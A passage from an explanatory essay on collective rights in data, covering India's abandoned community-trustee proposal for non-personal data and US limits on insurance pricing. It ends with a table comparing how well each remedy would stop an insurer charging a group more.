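India came close to trying the opposite approach, in which the law gives communities rights in data. In 2020 a government committee led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a founder of the technology company Infosys, proposed rules for non-personal data, including anonymised data. Under these rules, a trustee would exercise a community's rights in data about it.

The committee defined a community broadly enough to include a village, people in the same occupation or a group that existed only online. In its first draft, it suggested that the health ministry could be the trustee for data on diabetes among Indian citizens. People with diabetes would then have had a representative without needing to organise, but they would not have chosen the ministry and could not have dismissed it. The ministry might also have wanted to share the data to help Indian companies,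 one of the proposal's main aims, even if patients wanted to keep it from insurers.

The committee's revised draft of December 2020 allowed non-profit organisations as well as public bodies to be trustees and put more weight on preventing harm to communities. A parliamentary committee later recommended one law for personal and non-personal data. The government withdrew its data protection bill in 2022. The 2023 act that replaced it covers only personal data, so the community rights never became law.

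### What would have stopped the insurer?

Lawmakers can also ban pricing based on group membership. A 2008 American law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, though it doesn't cover life insurance. Such a ban doesn't require anyone to speak for the group, but lawmakers do have to name the group. If they banned prices based on membership of G, the insurer could instead base prices on the postcode where most of G's members live.

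The Affordable Care Act of 2010 avoids this by listing what health insurers *may* use to set premiums. For individuals and small employers, premiums can vary only with age, tobacco use, the area where people live, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Insurers therefore can't charge by membership in any other group, including groups that nobody has discovered yet. The states set the areas, so insurers can't draw one around a single street.

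Applied to the hospital example, the remedies compare like this:

| Remedy | Who decides | Would it stop the higher price for G? |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal code or OCAP | The community's own institutions | Only if G had such institutions and the hospital was bound by their terms |
| Wider ethics review of research | An ethics board | No, because the insurer wasn't doing research |
| Collective impact assessment | A supervising authority | Perhaps, if somebody noticed G and the authority could forbid the price |
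| Right to reasonable inferences | The insurer first, then a regulator or court | Perhaps, but better data might justify the price |
| Limits on model purposes | A regulator enforcing the stated purpose | No, since the insurer used a table |
| Data solidarity | A public body that judges value and risk | Yes, if it classed the price as risky and of little value |
| Indian-style trustee | A ministry or non-profit | Perhaps, if it could stop the hospital's release |
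| Ban on pricing by G | Lawmakers | Yes, until the insurer found a proxy |
| List of permitted factors | Lawmakers | Yes, unless the list included G or a close proxy |

The list of permitted factors protects G best and would still let the clinic and medical researchers use the 30% figure, but customers outside G would pay €40 more. Lawmakers also have to choose the factors. The American list lets insurers charge smokers more, which reflects a view about which risks people should pay for themselves.

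Such a list suits insurance because an insurer can set a price from a few facts. An employer choosing between job applicants can't rely on one list, since the relevant skills differ from job to job. A list of pricing factors would not have helped the Havasupai, who needed a say in what researchers studied and published.
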